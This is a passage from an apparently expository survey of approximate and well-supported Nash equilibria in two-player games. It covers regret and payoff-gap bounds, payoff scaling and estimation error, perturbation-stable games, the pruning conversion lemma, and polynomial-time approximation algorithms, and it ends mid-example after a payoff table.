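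In a zero-sum game, an approximate equilibrium strategy does protect the player who uses it. In the constant-sum form, the column player receives s − x'Ry for some constant s. The row player can guarantee a payoff of at least v, the value of the game, and the column player can keep the row player from getting more than v. Let (x, y) be a profile with regrets ε_r and ε_c.

1. The row player can get at least v against any y, so max_i (Ry)_i ≥ v. Since the row player's regret is ε_r, x'Ry ≥ v − ε_r.
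2. The column player's best response to x is the column that leaves the row player least. Since the column player's regret is ε_c, switching to that column lowers the row player's payoff by exactly ε_c. So min_j (R'x)_j = x'Ry − ε_c.
3. Together these give min_j (R'x)_j ≥ v − ε_r − ε_c.

By playing x, the row player therefore gets at least v − ε_r − ε_c against every column, and so against every mixture of columns. In an ε-NE this is at least v − 2ε. The column player has a corresponding guarantee by the same argument. When ε = 0, the row player's guarantee is v. Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis (2022) use this fact as the starting point for their algorithm in *A Polynomial-Time Algorithm for 1/2-Well-Supported Nash Equilibria in Bimatrix Games*.

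The second step fails in the stag hunt. The column player's regret measures what that player could gain by switching. It limits the harm to the row player only if one player's gain is the other's loss.

The support condition doesn't improve the v − 2ε bound. Suppose the top row pays the row player 0.5 in both columns, the bottom row pays 0.45 on the left and 0.40 on the right, and the column player gets 1 minus these amounts. The value v is 0.5. The pair (bottom, left) is a 0.05-WSNE, because each player could gain only 0.05 by switching. If the column player moves to the right, the bottom row earns 0.40, which is v − 2ε.

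### Distance from an exact equilibrium, and from a good outcome

In the prisoner's dilemma, a dominated action could take all of the probability once ε reached 1/6. For any ε, however small, a game exists in which the same thing happens:

| | Only column |
|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 1 |
| **Bottom** | 1 − ε, 0 |

In the only exact equilibrium, the row player always plays the top row. Always playing the bottom row is an ε-WSNE. The usual measure of the difference between two strategies is variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. Here it is 1, the maximum.

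If ε-equilibria lie far from the exact ones, predicting what players will do may be impossible even in principle, as Awasthi, Balcan and colleagues point out in *On nash-equilibria of approximation-stable games*. They therefore study (ε, Δ)-approximation-stable games, in which every ε-NE lies within variation distance Δ of some exact equilibrium, taking the larger of the two players' distances. Balcan and Braverman (2010), in *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation Resilient Games*, use a looser, well-supported version that requires this only of ε-WSNEs. Whether approximate equilibria lie close to exact ones depends on the game, and neither notion of approximate equilibrium guarantees it.

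The three-row game has this property, and the support condition makes a difference there. For ε below 0.5, no ε-WSNE includes row B. The row player also cannot use T or M alone, because the column player would have to respond with the column that beats it, leaving that row with a gap of 1. So both T and M are in the support, and for the same reason both columns are. The columns earn x_M and x_T, which can differ by at most ε, so each of these probabilities is within ε/2 of one half. The same holds for the column player's strategy, so every ε-WSNE is within ε/2 of the exact equilibrium. An ε-NE can put probability 2ε on row B, so it can be 2ε away from the exact equilibrium. At ε = 0.05, every ε-WSNE is within 0.025 of the exact equilibrium, while an ε-NE can be 0.10 away.

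In any one game, the largest possible distance from an approximate equilibrium to the nearest exact one shrinks to zero as ε does, because regret changes continuously with the probabilities. But no single rate holds for all games, as the table with one column shows.

The same table shows that a small ε doesn't guarantee a good payoff. When the row player plays the bottom row, they lose only ε, but the column player gets 0 instead of 1. The column player's regret is still zero because there is no other column to switch to. Regret measures what a player could gain by acting differently, so it doesn't include a loss that only the other player could prevent.

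Exact equilibria can also be poor outcomes, as in the fare game. Two hunters who both go for hares are in equilibrium and get 0.5 each, though they could have had 1 each. Exact equilibria can also be very unequal. Suppose two players each claim either 0.1 or 0.9 of a prize worth 1. Each receives their claim if the claims add up to at most 1, and otherwise both get nothing. It is an exact equilibrium for one player to claim 0.9 and the other 0.1, because the player with 0.1 would get nothing by claiming more. In the only equilibrium where both players use the same strategy, each claims 0.9 with probability 8/9 and expects to get 0.1, which is their security level, the least that any exact equilibrium can pay them.

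## Payoff scale and payoff errors

Because payoffs are normalized to lie between 0 and 1, ε measures a loss as a share of the payoff range. If a game pays between 0 and 100 dollars, players in a 0.05-WSNE use only actions whose expected payoff is at most 5 dollars below that of the best action. In a 0.5-WSNE the gap can be as large as 50 dollars, so a player who could expect 90 dollars may still play an action with an expected payoff of 40.

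### Changing the units

Multiplying all of a player's payoffs by a positive number c multiplies that player's expected payoffs and action gaps by c. Chen and colleagues note that regret scales the same way, so an ε-NE becomes a cε-NE. The players' payoffs can also be in different units. If one unit is worth 10 dollars to the commuter in the fare game and 1,000 dollars to the inspector, a 0.05-WSNE allows the commuter to lose up to 50 cents and the inspector up to 50 dollars.

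Adding a constant to all of a player's payoffs changes no gap, and the constant can differ across the opponent's actions. If the row player receives an extra c_j whenever the column player picks column j, every row's expected payoff rises by the same amount, Σ c_j y_j, so the differences between rows stay the same. *Game Transformations That Preserve Nash Equilibria or Best Response Sets* (Tewolde, 2021) proves that, among rules that replace each payoff by some function of that payoff, only rescaling and these shifts preserve the Nash equilibria of every game. Squaring all the payoffs, for instance, alters the equilibria of some games.

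These shifts make the payoff range a less solid yardstick than it seems. Suppose the row player's payoffs in dollars are:

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 100 | 2 |
| **Bottom** | 98 | 0 |

Suppose the row player's payoffs, in dollars, are 100 and 2 in the top row and 98 and 0 in the bottom row. Dividing by 100 gives the bottom row a gap of 0.02 from the best response, so a 0.02-WSNE doesn't restrict the row player at all. Subtracting 98 from the left column first leaves payoffs of 2 and 0 in both columns, and dividing those by 2 gives the bottom row a gap of 1. The loss is 2 dollars either way. A row's gap can't exceed the largest difference between two entries in the same column, so it helps to compare ε with that difference as well as with the whole range.

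### Low payoffs and relative error

Every profile is a 1-WSNE, and low payoffs can make a much smaller ε equally uninformative. If neither player's best response earns more than ε, the profile is an ε-WSNE whatever actions they use, because no payoff is negative and so no action can have a gap above ε. Deligkas and colleagues use this at ε = 1/2 for the easiest case of their algorithm. High payoffs also limit the gap. *Approximate well-supported Nash equilibria in symmetric bimatrix games* (2014) shows that if every row in use earns at least v and every column in use at least u, the profile is a (1 − min(v, u))-WSNE, since no best response can earn more than 1.

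For example, two people each choose one of 100 meeting places or stay at home. Both get 1 if they pick the same place, and otherwise both get 0. Suppose each stays at home half the time and goes to each place with probability 0.005. Going to any place earns 0.005 on average and staying at home earns 0, so this is a 0.005-WSNE, even though a player who stays at home gets none of the expected payoff available from going out.

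Relative error, also called multiplicative error, accounts for this by dividing the gap by the best-response payoff. The additive error used so far is the gap itself. In a relative ε-WSNE with non-negative payoffs, every action in the support earns at least 1 − ε times as much as a best response. An action that earns 5 dollars when the best earns 10 has a relative gap of 0.5, and one that earns 95 when the best earns 100 has a relative gap of 0.05. The additive gap is 5 dollars in both cases. The meeting-place profile is a relative ε-WSNE only for ε = 1.

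With payoffs between 0 and 1, a relative ε-WSNE is also an additive ε-WSNE, because ε times the best-response payoff is at most ε. Conversely, an additive ε-WSNE is a relative (ε/b)-WSNE if both players' best responses earn at least b.

Multiplying all payoffs by a positive constant doesn't change relative error, but adding a constant does. Row B in the three-row game earns 0 where the best row earns 0.5, a relative gap of 1. If the row player gets an extra 1 in every cell, B earns 1 against 1.5, so its relative gap falls to 1/3 while its additive gap stays at 0.5. Relative error therefore makes sense only if a payoff of zero has a real meaning, such as earning nothing. For payoffs that can be negative, *Pure-Circuit* (2022) measures the shortfall against the absolute value of the better action's payoff. Relative approximation is also harder to compute, and Daskalakis proved that it is PPAD-complete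 even for constant ε. Without a qualifier, "ε-WSNE" means additive error.

### Exact equilibria of nearby games

An ε-WSNE can also be described without mentioning gaps. **A profile is an ε-WSNE exactly when it is an exact equilibrium of some game whose payoffs differ from the original ones by at most ε/2 per entry.**

To prove the first direction, take an ε-WSNE (x, y) and change the row player's payoffs as follows.

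1. For each row i in the support, add g_i − ε/2 to every entry, where g_i is the row's gap. Since g_i lies between 0 and ε, the change is at most ε/2 in size.
2. For every other row, subtract ε/2 from every entry.

Each row i in the support earned max_k (Ry)_k − g_i and now earns max_k (Ry)_k − ε/2. Any other row earned at most max_k (Ry)_k and now earns at most max_k (Ry)_k − ε/2, so every row in the support is a best response. The same changes to the columns of C make every column in the support a best response, so (x, y) is an exact equilibrium of the new game.

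Conversely, if each payoff entry differs by at most ε/2 between the two games, so does each action's expected payoff. A best response in the new game is therefore at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε worse than the best response in the original.

Balcan and Braverman (2017) use both halves of this argument as steps in a longer proof in *Nash Equilibria in Perturbation-Stable Games*, but they do not state the result on its own.

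In the three-row game with x = (0.45, 0.45, 0.10) and y = (0.5, 0.5), the row player's largest gap is 0.5. The construction subtracts 0.25 from rows T and M and adds 0.25 to row B. The column player's largest gap is 0.10, so subtracting 0.05 from column L and adding 0.05 to column R is enough.

| | L | R |
|---|---|---|
| **T** | 0.75, −0.05 | −0.25, 1.05 |
| **M** | −0.25, 0.95 | 0.75, 0.05 |
| **B** | 0.25, 0.95 | 0.25, 0.05 |

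All three rows now earn 0.25 and both columns earn 0.5, so the profile is an exact equilibrium.

Some of these payoffs must lie outside the range from 0 to 1. If all payoffs had to stay in the range and could change by at most 0.25, T would earn at least 0.75 against L and 0 against R, or at least 0.375 on average, while B could earn at most 0.25. The changes would have to reach 1/3 before B could tie with the other rows. Balcan and Braverman also let changed payoffs leave the range, so that their definition of a stable game scales properly when all the payoffs are multiplied by a constant.

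By this result, a profile's largest gap is twice the smallest payoff error that would make the profile an exact equilibrium. An observer who sees the row player sometimes use B, and believes that both players are choosing optimally, must conclude that at least one entry in the payoff table is wrong by at least 0.25.

This property does not generally hold for an ε-NE with the same ε. If B's probability falls to 0.001, each player's regret falls to 0.0005, but the nearest game in which the profile is an exact equilibrium is still 0.25 away. The correction needed to make B a best response doesn't depend on how often the row player plays it. Since an ε-NE can include an action with a gap of 1, the correction can be as large as half the payoff range, however small ε is.

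### Payoffs known only from estimates

In practice the payoff table is often an estimate. If every entry is within η of its true value, an exact equilibrium of the estimated game is a 2η-WSNE of the true game. For example, if payoffs range from 0 to 100 dollars and the estimates are accurate to 2 dollars, no action played in the computed equilibrium can be more than 4 dollars worse than the best action.

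The bound of twice the estimation error can't be improved. If two rows truly earn 0.50 and 0.46 in every column, and the estimates put both at 0.48, the worse row can be played in an exact equilibrium of the estimated game. Each estimate is off by 0.02, and the worse row truly earns 0.04 less than the better one.

If the computed profile is only an ε-WSNE of the estimated game, it is an (ε + 2η)-WSNE of the true game. The profile is an exact equilibrium of some game whose payoffs are within ε/2 of the estimated ones, so they are within ε/2 + η of the true ones.

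The literature on estimated games usually states these bounds in terms of regret. *A Generalised Method for Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis* (2018) shows that an equilibrium of the estimated game is a 2η-NE of the true game. *Learning Equilibria of Simulation-Based Games* (Areyan Viqueira, Cousins and colleagues, 2019) shows that, conversely, every exact equilibrium of the true game is a 2η-NE of the estimated one, and that every 2η-NE of the estimated game is a 4η-NE of the true one. Someone looking for all the true equilibria can therefore search only the 2η-NEs of the estimated game, or the smaller set of 2η-WSNEs, which also contains every true equilibrium. Every 2η-WSNE of the estimated game is a 4η-WSNE of the true game.

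Estimating every payoff accurately takes many samples. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* shows that, for payoff samples between 0 and 1, ln(2K/δ)/(2η²) samples per cell keep every error to at most η with probability at least 1 − δ, where K is the number of payoffs to estimate. A game with 100 actions per player has 10,000 cells and K = 20,000. With η = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, each cell needs about 2,700 samples, or 27 million in total, and an exact equilibrium of the estimated game is then guaranteed only to be a 0.1-well-supported equilibrium of the true game. Halving η quadruples the number of samples.

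A row's expected payoff depends only on the columns that the opponent plays, so errors in other columns do not change how far the row falls short of the best row. *Efficient Nash Equilibrium Computation for Cybersecurity Games* (Lanier, Farmer and Vorobeychik, 2026) estimates payoffs by simulating attacks on a computer network, and proves a bound on regret that weights each error by the probability of the opponent's action. Suppose the errors are at most 0.02 in the columns that the opponent plays and 0.3 in a column that the opponent never plays. The usual bound on the row player's regret is 0.6, and the weighted bound is 0.04. On three synthetic games, the paper's bounds were four to six times tighter than the usual one.

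Simulating every action against each action in the opponent's support removes the effect of unsimulated cells entirely. With 100 actions per player and five in each support, that is 975 cells out of 10,000. But the supports are known only after solving the game, so Lanier and colleagues alternate between solving and simulating.

Payoff errors can do harm only by overestimating an action that the player uses or underestimating a better alternative. If the estimates overstate an action's expected payoff by 0.2 and the player uses it 1% of the time, the error can raise the player's regret by at most 0.002 but the action's gap by as much as 0.2. For a computed equilibrium to be well supported, the estimates for its rarely used actions therefore need to be as accurate as those for its common ones.

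### Games whose equilibria barely move

A 2η-WSNE may still be far from every exact equilibrium of the true game. Balcan and Braverman study games in which this can't happen. Their motivation is that payoffs are usually estimates. The payoffs to two companies entering a market, for instance, may depend on the future price of oil.

They call a game (η, Δ)-perturbation-stable if, whenever its entries change by at most η, every exact equilibrium of the new game is within variation distance Δ of some exact equilibrium of the original. They prove that this is equivalent to every 2η-WSNE of the original game lying within Δ of one of its exact equilibria, because, by the nearby-game result, the exact equilibria of all games within η of the original are precisely its 2η-WSNEs.

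The link between payoff errors and approximate equilibria would fail with ε-NE in place of ε-WSNE. In one example, each player has a good action and a bad action whose payoff is always lower by a fixed margin. If the margin is 0.1, the only 0.05-WSNE is the exact equilibrium, but in a 0.05-NE both players can play their bad action with probability 0.5. Payoff changes of up to 0.025 don't move the equilibrium, yet ε-NE allows these other strategies because it limits only regret.

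If every payoff in the three-row game changes by less than 0.25, the equilibrium moves by no more than the largest change, because every ε-WSNE with ε below 0.5 is within ε/2 of the exact equilibrium. If payoffs change by 0.25, row B can enter the support. For example, the profile x = (0.25, 0, 0.75), y = (0.5, 0.5) is an equilibrium of one of the changed games, at a distance of 0.75 from the original equilibrium.

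Stable games can have many equilibria. Awasthi and colleagues had required all approximate equilibria to lie near a single exact one, which excludes most games with several equilibria. Balcan and Braverman describe a meeting game in which staying at home gives a payoff of 0.5, meeting gives 1 and failing to meet gives 0. With nine meeting places, the game has ten pure equilibria and 45 mixed ones, yet for ε below 1/6 every ε-WSNE lies within 2ε of one of them.

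Stability also makes approximate equilibria easier to find, and the proof depends on the support condition. Suppose the row player in some equilibrium spreads a substantial part of the probability thinly over many rows. Balcan and Braverman show that the player could then move probability 3Δ from some of these rows to others while changing the difference between the column player's payoffs from any two columns by at most ε. The row player still uses only best responses, since the opponent's strategy and the row player's support have not changed, so the new profile is an ε-WSNE. The move can be chosen so that this profile is more than Δ from every exact equilibrium, which contradicts stability.

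If a stable game doesn't have too many equilibria, each equilibrium strategy must put most of its probability on a few actions. Some ε-WSNE then has a small support, of order (Δ/ε)² log(1 + 1/Δ) log n for n actions per player. General games need order (log n)/ε². With ε = 0.01 and Δ = 0.02, these sizes are about 16 log n and 10,000 log n before constant factors. The constant in the proof exceeds 3,000, so the saving matters mostly when ε is very small.

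The advantage disappears if the equilibria can move too far. Balcan and Braverman show that when Δ is as large as a certain constant times ε^(1/4), finding an ε-NE of a stable game is as hard as finding an equilibrium of an arbitrary game to within an error of order ε^(1/4).

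## Turning an approximate equilibrium into a well-supported one

An ε-NE may contain bad actions at low probability. The natural repair is to prune each strategy, which means deleting its high-gap actions and rescaling the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. But each player's gaps depend on the opponent's strategy, so if the opponent also prunes, an action that was nearly the best may no longer be. Chen and colleagues proved that one can still compute an ε-WSNE in polynomial time from any (ε²/8)-NE of a two-player game with payoffs between 0 and 1.

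### The pruning lemma

Start from an (ε²/8)-NE (x, y) and do the following.

1. Compute the gap of every row against y and of every column against x.
2. Delete every row and every column with a gap of ε/2 or more.
3. Rescale the remaining probabilities in each strategy, which gives a new profile (u, v).

This is very little work. With 1,000 actions per player, the gaps take about two million multiplications.

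The proof first bounds the deleted probability. The ε/t bound on rarely used actions implies that a player whose regret is at most ε²/8 puts total probability at most ε/4 on actions with a gap of ε/2 or more. Since ε/4 is less than 1, each player keeps at least one action.

When the column player prunes, a probability of at most ε/4 moves from the deleted columns to the surviving ones. Payoffs lie between 0 and 1, so the row player's expected payoff from any row changes by at most ε/4. The gap between two rows' payoffs therefore grows by at most ε/2, since at worst the better row gains ε/4 and the other loses ε/4.

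Each remaining row had a gap below ε/2 against y, so its gap against v is below ε. The same argument covers the columns, so (u, v) is an ε-WSNE. The repaired profile is also close to the original, since each player's strategy moved by at most ε/4 in variation distance.

An older form of the lemma is much weaker because it starts from an ε²/(8n)-NE, where n is the number of actions per player. Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou (2007) quote it in *Progress in Approximate Nash Equilibria* from *Computing Nash Equilibria*, by Chen, Deng and Teng. The factor of n comes from bounding the probability of each deleted action separately and then adding up as many as n of these bounds. Bounding the total probability in one step, as above, avoids it. For ε = 0.1 and 100 actions, the older form needs a regret of at most 0.0000125, and the newer one needs at most 0.00125.

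### Choosing the threshold

The threshold of ε/2 is the best choice for this argument. To see why, start from a δ-NE and delete every action with a gap of t or more. The deleted probability is at most δ/t, so the opponent's gaps grow by at most 2δ/t, and every surviving action ends with a gap of at most

t + 2δ/t.

A lower threshold removes more bad actions but changes the opponent's payoffs more. The sum is smallest at t = √(2δ), where both terms are equal and the sum is √(8δ). Setting this equal to ε gives δ = ε²/8 and t = ε/2.

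| Target ε | Regret δ needed | Threshold | Most probability a player deletes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.0000125 | 0.005 | 0.0025 |
| 0.1 | 0.00125 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| 0.5 | 0.03125 | 0.25 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

Every profile is a 1-WSNE, so the lemma guarantees nothing when δ is 1/8 or more. This means it can't usefully be applied to the output of any known polynomial-time algorithm for general games, since the best regret guarantee so far is about 0.30954 (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026, *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players*). Players who learn by repeated play can reach a smaller regret, but they need many more rounds.

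Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *A survey on algorithms for Nash equilibria in finite normal-form games*, conclude from the lemma that all results about ε-NE carry over to ε-WSNE. This holds for results in which ε can be arbitrarily small. For example, Fearnley and colleagues note that a polynomial-time approximation scheme, which reaches any fixed ε above zero in polynomial time, exists for one notion exactly if it exists for the other. The conclusion does not hold for an algorithm that guarantees only ε = 0.3.

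The lemma's bound can also be very loose. In the three-row game, the profile x = (0.45, 0.45, 0.10), y = (0.5, 0.5) has δ = 0.05, so the threshold is √0.1, or about 0.316. Row B is removed because its gap of 0.5 exceeds the threshold, while column R stays because its gap is only 0.10. Rescaling gives (0.5, 0.5, 0) against (0.5, 0.5), the exact equilibrium, although the lemma guarantees only a 0.632-WSNE.

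With a threshold of 0.1, the same profile would have become only a 1-WSNE. That threshold also deletes column R, so the column player always plays L, and row M earns 0 where T earns 1. Pruning again does not help, because once M is removed, the row player always plays T, against which L earns 0 and R would earn 1.

The factor of 8 covers the case where all the deleted probability moves to the worst possible column. Proportional rescaling spreads it more evenly, so a closer count gives a better constant. Suppose row i trails another row by at most t against y, and the column player deletes columns with total probability P. Those columns contributed at most P in row i's favour, so on the surviving columns it trails by at most t + P. Rescaling divides this by 1 − P, so the new gap is at most (t + P)/(1 − P). With P = δ/t, the best threshold is still ε/2, but the starting regret can be as large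 as ε²/(4(1 + ε)). For ε = 0.1 that is about 0.0023, almost twice the value in the table. At ε = 1 it is again 1/8, so the guarantee runs out at the same point.

### Where the square root comes from

An action with probability p and gap g adds pg to its player's regret. If the player keeps the action, its gap of g remains. If the player deletes it, the opponent's gaps can grow by up to 2p. Three actions that each add 0.01 to the regret show the trade-off:

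| Probability | Gap if kept | Most the opponent's gaps can grow if deleted |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1 | 0.02 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 1 |

Deleting the top action moves little probability, and keeping the bottom one leaves little regret. The middle action has p = g = √δ, so deleting it moves more probability than deleting the top one, and keeping it leaves more regret than keeping the bottom one.

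Li and colleagues give an example of the easy kind, in which a player puts probability ε on a column with a gap of 1. The profile is an ε-NE but only a 1-WSNE, and deleting the column leaves an exact equilibrium. Deleting an action doesn't change the opponent's gaps if the opponent's comparisons between their own actions don't depend on it. In Balcan and Braverman's game with a fixed margin between good and bad actions, for example, both players can drop their bad actions without changing each other's gaps.

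The next game is a hard case.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 1, 0 | 1, 0.25 |
| **Bottom** | 0.75, 1 | 0.75, 0 |

The row player plays Bottom with probability 0.2, and the column player always plays Left. Bottom earns 0.25 less than Top, so the row player's regret is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. Left and Right both earn 0.2, so the column player has no regret, and the profile is a 0.05-NE. If the row player keeps Bottom, Bottom has a gap of 0.25. If the row player drops it, Left earns 0 and Right earns 0.25, so Left has a gap of 0.25. Any repair that uses only Top, Bottom and Left therefore leaves a gap of at least 0.25, slightly more than √0.05 ≈ 0.224.

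The same thing can happen at any δ up to 1/2. Choose p so that p²/(1 − p) = δ, let the row player play Bottom with probability p, and replace both margins of 0.25 by p/(1 − p). The new margin is always more than √δ. So a repair that uses only the actions already in play must sometimes leave an error of order √δ, and only the constant in front of √δ can be improved.

When only one player has regret, the constant is also known exactly. Suppose that is the row player. The column player has nothing to delete, so the row player's gaps do not change. With δ = 0.05 and a threshold of 0.25, the row player deletes a probability of at most 0.2. The more careful count then bounds the column player's new gaps by 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, which the game above attains.

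A repair could also use new actions. Here (Top, Right) is an exact equilibrium and the only ε-WSNE with ε below 0.25. But the column player has to abandon their strategy completely to reach it, so the result is no longer a correction of the original profile.

There appears to be no published lower bound on how much a general conversion must lose in a two-player game. For games with many players, Chen, Cheng and Tang (2015), in *Well-Supported versus Approximate Nash Equilibria*, write that they know of no procedure better than pruning within the same game, though this does not prove that none exists. The closest result to a lower bound is for graphical games, in which each player's payoff depends only on a few neighbours. Deng and colleagues recall that when every player in such a game has two actions, mixing evenly always gives a 1/2-NE, and finding an ε-WSNE is PPAD-hard for every constant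 ε below 1. An efficient way to turn any 1/2-NE into an ε-WSNE with ε below 1 would therefore solve a PPAD-hard problem. This rules out an efficient conversion at δ = 1/2, where pruning gives no guarantee anyway, but leaves open whether a better method could avoid the square root at small δ.

### Solving for the best probabilities

Pruning decides which actions to keep but makes no attempt to choose good probabilities for them. Linear programming can do that, because a player's gaps depend on the opponent's probabilities and not on the player's own. Fearnley and colleagues fix a set of rows S_r and a set of columns S_c and solve two separate programs. The first finds probabilities y on S_c, and the smallest number e, such that

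(Ry)_k − (Ry)_i ≤ e for every row i in S_r and every row k.

The first program chooses y on S_c to minimize the largest payoff gap between a row in S_r and the best row. The second does the same for the columns in S_c by choosing x on S_r. Together, the two solutions form an ε-WSNE, where ε is the larger of the two values of e. Fearnley and colleagues prove that no WSNE with exactly these supports has a smaller ε. The solution can still satisfy the guarantee with a smaller ε, because the programs may give some actions in S_r or S_c probability zero, and the gaps of those actions then no longer count.

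In the fare game, the profile x = (0.5, 0.5), y = (0.2, 0.8) has a regret of 0.24 and a largest gap of 0.3. That regret is too large for the lemma to guarantee anything. Run on the same supports, the two programs return the exact equilibrium, x = (0.8, 0.2) and y = (0.4, 0.6).

The programs take the supports as given, so a bad action on the list can spoil the result. In the three-row game, the first program cannot get below 0.5, B's smallest gap, when all three rows are listed, but it reaches 0 with only T and M. It therefore makes sense to prune first and then solve the programs on the remaining actions. Since the pruned profile is a WSNE with those supports, the result can't be worse than the lemma's √(8δ).

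One can also try every threshold. Lowering the threshold changes a player's support only when it passes the gap of an action in use, so if the players use 20 rows and 30 columns, there are at most 600 pairs of pruned supports, even with a different threshold for each player. Solving two programs for each pair and keeping the best result still takes polynomial time. In the hard case above, this still gives 0.25, because the better profile needs a column that the original profile doesn't use.

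### More than two players

With three or more players, the programs are no longer linear, because a player's expected payoff involves products of several opponents' probabilities. Pruning still works, but each opponent's deletions can change a player's payoff gaps, and these changes add up. For n players, *Playing Anonymous Games using Simple Strategies* (2016) gives a conversion from an ε²/(4n)-NE to an ε-WSNE (the familiar ε²/8 for two players). With 100 players and ε = 0.1, this conversion requires regret of at most 0.000025.

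The bound does not always depend on the number of players. In a polymatrix game, each player plays a two-player game against each of several others, using the same strategy in all of them, and adds up the payoffs. If the total stays within a fixed range, each opponent accounts for only a share of it, which limits the effect of deleting some of that opponent's strategies. *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria* (2016) prunes such games at a threshold of ε + √ε and obtains a largest gap of at most ε + 5√ε. This bound also has a square root, but no factor for the number of players.

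Chen, Cheng and Tang avoid both the square root and the dependence on the number of players by changing the game before looking for an equilibrium. Suppose each of the n players has α actions.

1. Replace each player by a group of 2α²⌈ln(n/ε)⌉ players. Each member chooses an action, and the group's action is the one that most members choose.
2. Pay each member what the original player would get from that member's own action against the actions of the other groups.
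3. Find an ε-NE of this larger game and compute, for each group, the probability that each action wins the vote.
4. Delete the actions that win with probability ε/n or less, and rescale.

The result is a 4αε-WSNE of the original game because the vote suppresses bad actions far more strongly than any single player does. By the bound from the section on the support condition, each member of a group plays an action with a gap of 2αε or more with probability at most 1/(2α). To win the vote, such an action needs at least a 1/α share of the members, twice its largest possible expected share. In a group of this size, the chance of this is at most ε/n, so step 4 removes the action. Step 4 deletes a total probability of at most αε/n per group, which does little harm even when added up over all the groups.

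An ε-WSNE of the original game can therefore be obtained from an ε/(4α)-NE of the larger game. With 100 players, two actions each and ε = 0.1, the regret can be as large as 0.0125, which is 500 times what pruning allows, but the larger game has 7,200 players. Chen, Cheng and Tang used this reduction to show that finding an ε-NE of a large game can take almost exponentially many payoff queries even when ε is a constant. Pruning had extended the earlier lower bound for ε-WSNE to ε-NE only for ε of order 1/n.

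The loss now depends on the number of actions, which makes the method unattractive for most two-player games. For two players, ε/(4α) is larger than ε²/8 only if each player has fewer than 2/ε actions, which is 20 when ε = 0.1. Even then, one must first find an approximate equilibrium among dozens of players instead of two.

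## Polynomial-time algorithms

No known polynomial-time algorithm gets arbitrarily close to equilibrium in every two-player game. Each known algorithm instead guarantees a fixed ε for all games with payoffs between 0 and 1. The best values of ε are about 0.309 for ε-NE and just above 0.5 for ε-WSNE. Different algorithms achieve these values, because an algorithm that keeps regret low may still play very bad actions.

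### Why a low regret is not enough

The simple method of Daskalakis, Mehta and Papadimitriou guarantees a regret of at most 0.5, but its result in the three-row game is poorly supported if it starts from row B. The column player's best response to B is L, which earns 1, and the row player's best response to L is T. The row player then mixes B and T evenly while the column player plays L. The row player earns 0.5 where T alone would earn 1, and the column player earns 0.5 from either column, so the profile is a 0.5-NE. But the row player plays B half the time, and B has a gap of 1, so the profile is not well supported for any ε below 1. Deleting B doesn't help, because the row player would then always play T, against which L earns 0 and R earns 1.

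Later algorithms have lower regret. After improvements to 0.382 and 0.364, Tsaknakis and Spirakis, in *An Optimization Approach for Approximate Nash Equilibria*, reached 0.3393 by treating the larger of the two players' regrets as a function to minimise. Their algorithm adjusts both strategies for as long as a small change lowers that function. If the regret is still too high when no small change helps, it builds a second profile from the strategies computed at the stopping point. The figure stood for about fifteen years, until Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis improved the second stage and reached 1/3. (Most of these guarantees, including the later ones, allow an arbitrarily small extra error.)

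In October 2026 Li and Li proved a guarantee of about 0.30954, below 1/3. OpenAI's coding agent Codex proposed and refined the candidate algorithms and developed the proof. Li and Li began the work after Davit Gondauri wrote to them about a preprint whose guarantee was below 1/3 by 7.5 × 10^−45. *Breaking the One-Player Extension Barrier* (Tang, Ding and Fang, 2026) gives Gondauri's current guarantee as about 0.30919.

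Symmetric games, in which the players have the same actions and would swap payoffs if they swapped actions, allow a slightly lower approximation error. Jaillet and Farina (2026), in *Breaking the 1/3 Barrier for Approximate Nash Equilibria in Symmetric Bimatrix Games*, guarantee 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.293, with both players using the same strategy. Their algorithm starts from the solution of a zero-sum game and repeatedly mixes in a little of another strategy, chosen to limit the payoffs of the actions that currently do best. Thirteen such steps are enough to guarantee 0.3.

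Pruning guarantees nothing at regrets this large, so an algorithm for well-supported equilibria has to control, from the start, the gap of every action it uses.

### Two-thirds from one zero-sum game

The first bound for well-supported equilibria was 5/6, and it depended on an unproved conjecture in graph theory. Kontogiannis and Spirakis (2010) then guaranteed 2/3 without any conjecture. An earlier version of their paper had claimed about 0.658, but they withdrew that claim. Their algorithm, as Fearnley and colleagues describe it, has two steps:

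1. Look for a cell of the payoff table in which both players get at least 1/3. If there is one, the players use that row and that column.
2. Otherwise, solve the zero-sum game in which the row player receives (R_ij − C_ij)/2 and the column player loses the same amount. The players use its solution (x, y) in the original game.

The first step is correct because no action earns more than 1, so an action that earns at least 1/3 has a gap of at most 2/3. If the search fails, every cell has at least one payoff below 1/3. The other is at most 1, so the two sum to less than 4/3.

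The proof of the second step uses this bound on the sum. For each row i, let r_i and c_i be the expected payoffs of the row player and the column player when the row player plays i and the column player plays y. Let i be a row in the support of x and k a best response to y in the original game, so that the gap of row i is g = r_k − r_i.

1. Row i is in the support of a solution to the zero-sum game, so it does at least as well there as row k: r_i − c_i ≥ r_k − c_k. Rearranging gives c_k − c_i ≥ r_k − r_i = g.
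2. No payoff is negative, so r_i and c_i are at least 0. Therefore r_k ≥ g and c_k ≥ g.
3. The sum r_k + c_k is an average over the cells of row k, each of which has a total below 4/3. So 2g < 4/3, and g < 2/3.

If row k would give the row player g more than row i, it must also give the column player at least g more, because otherwise the row player would prefer k in the zero-sum game. Both players would then earn at least g in row k, but the payoffs in the cells are too small for that if g is 2/3 or more. The same argument with the players swapped applies to the columns.

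The whole algorithm needs one pass over the payoff table and the solution of one zero-sum game, which is a single linear program.

### Shifting probability

The proof also shows that the algorithm's gap gets close to 2/3 only if both players earn almost nothing in a row that the row player uses, and almost 2/3 each in the best row. The following game, adapted from an example by Fearnley and colleagues, has this property.

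| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0.33, 1 | 1, 0.33 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

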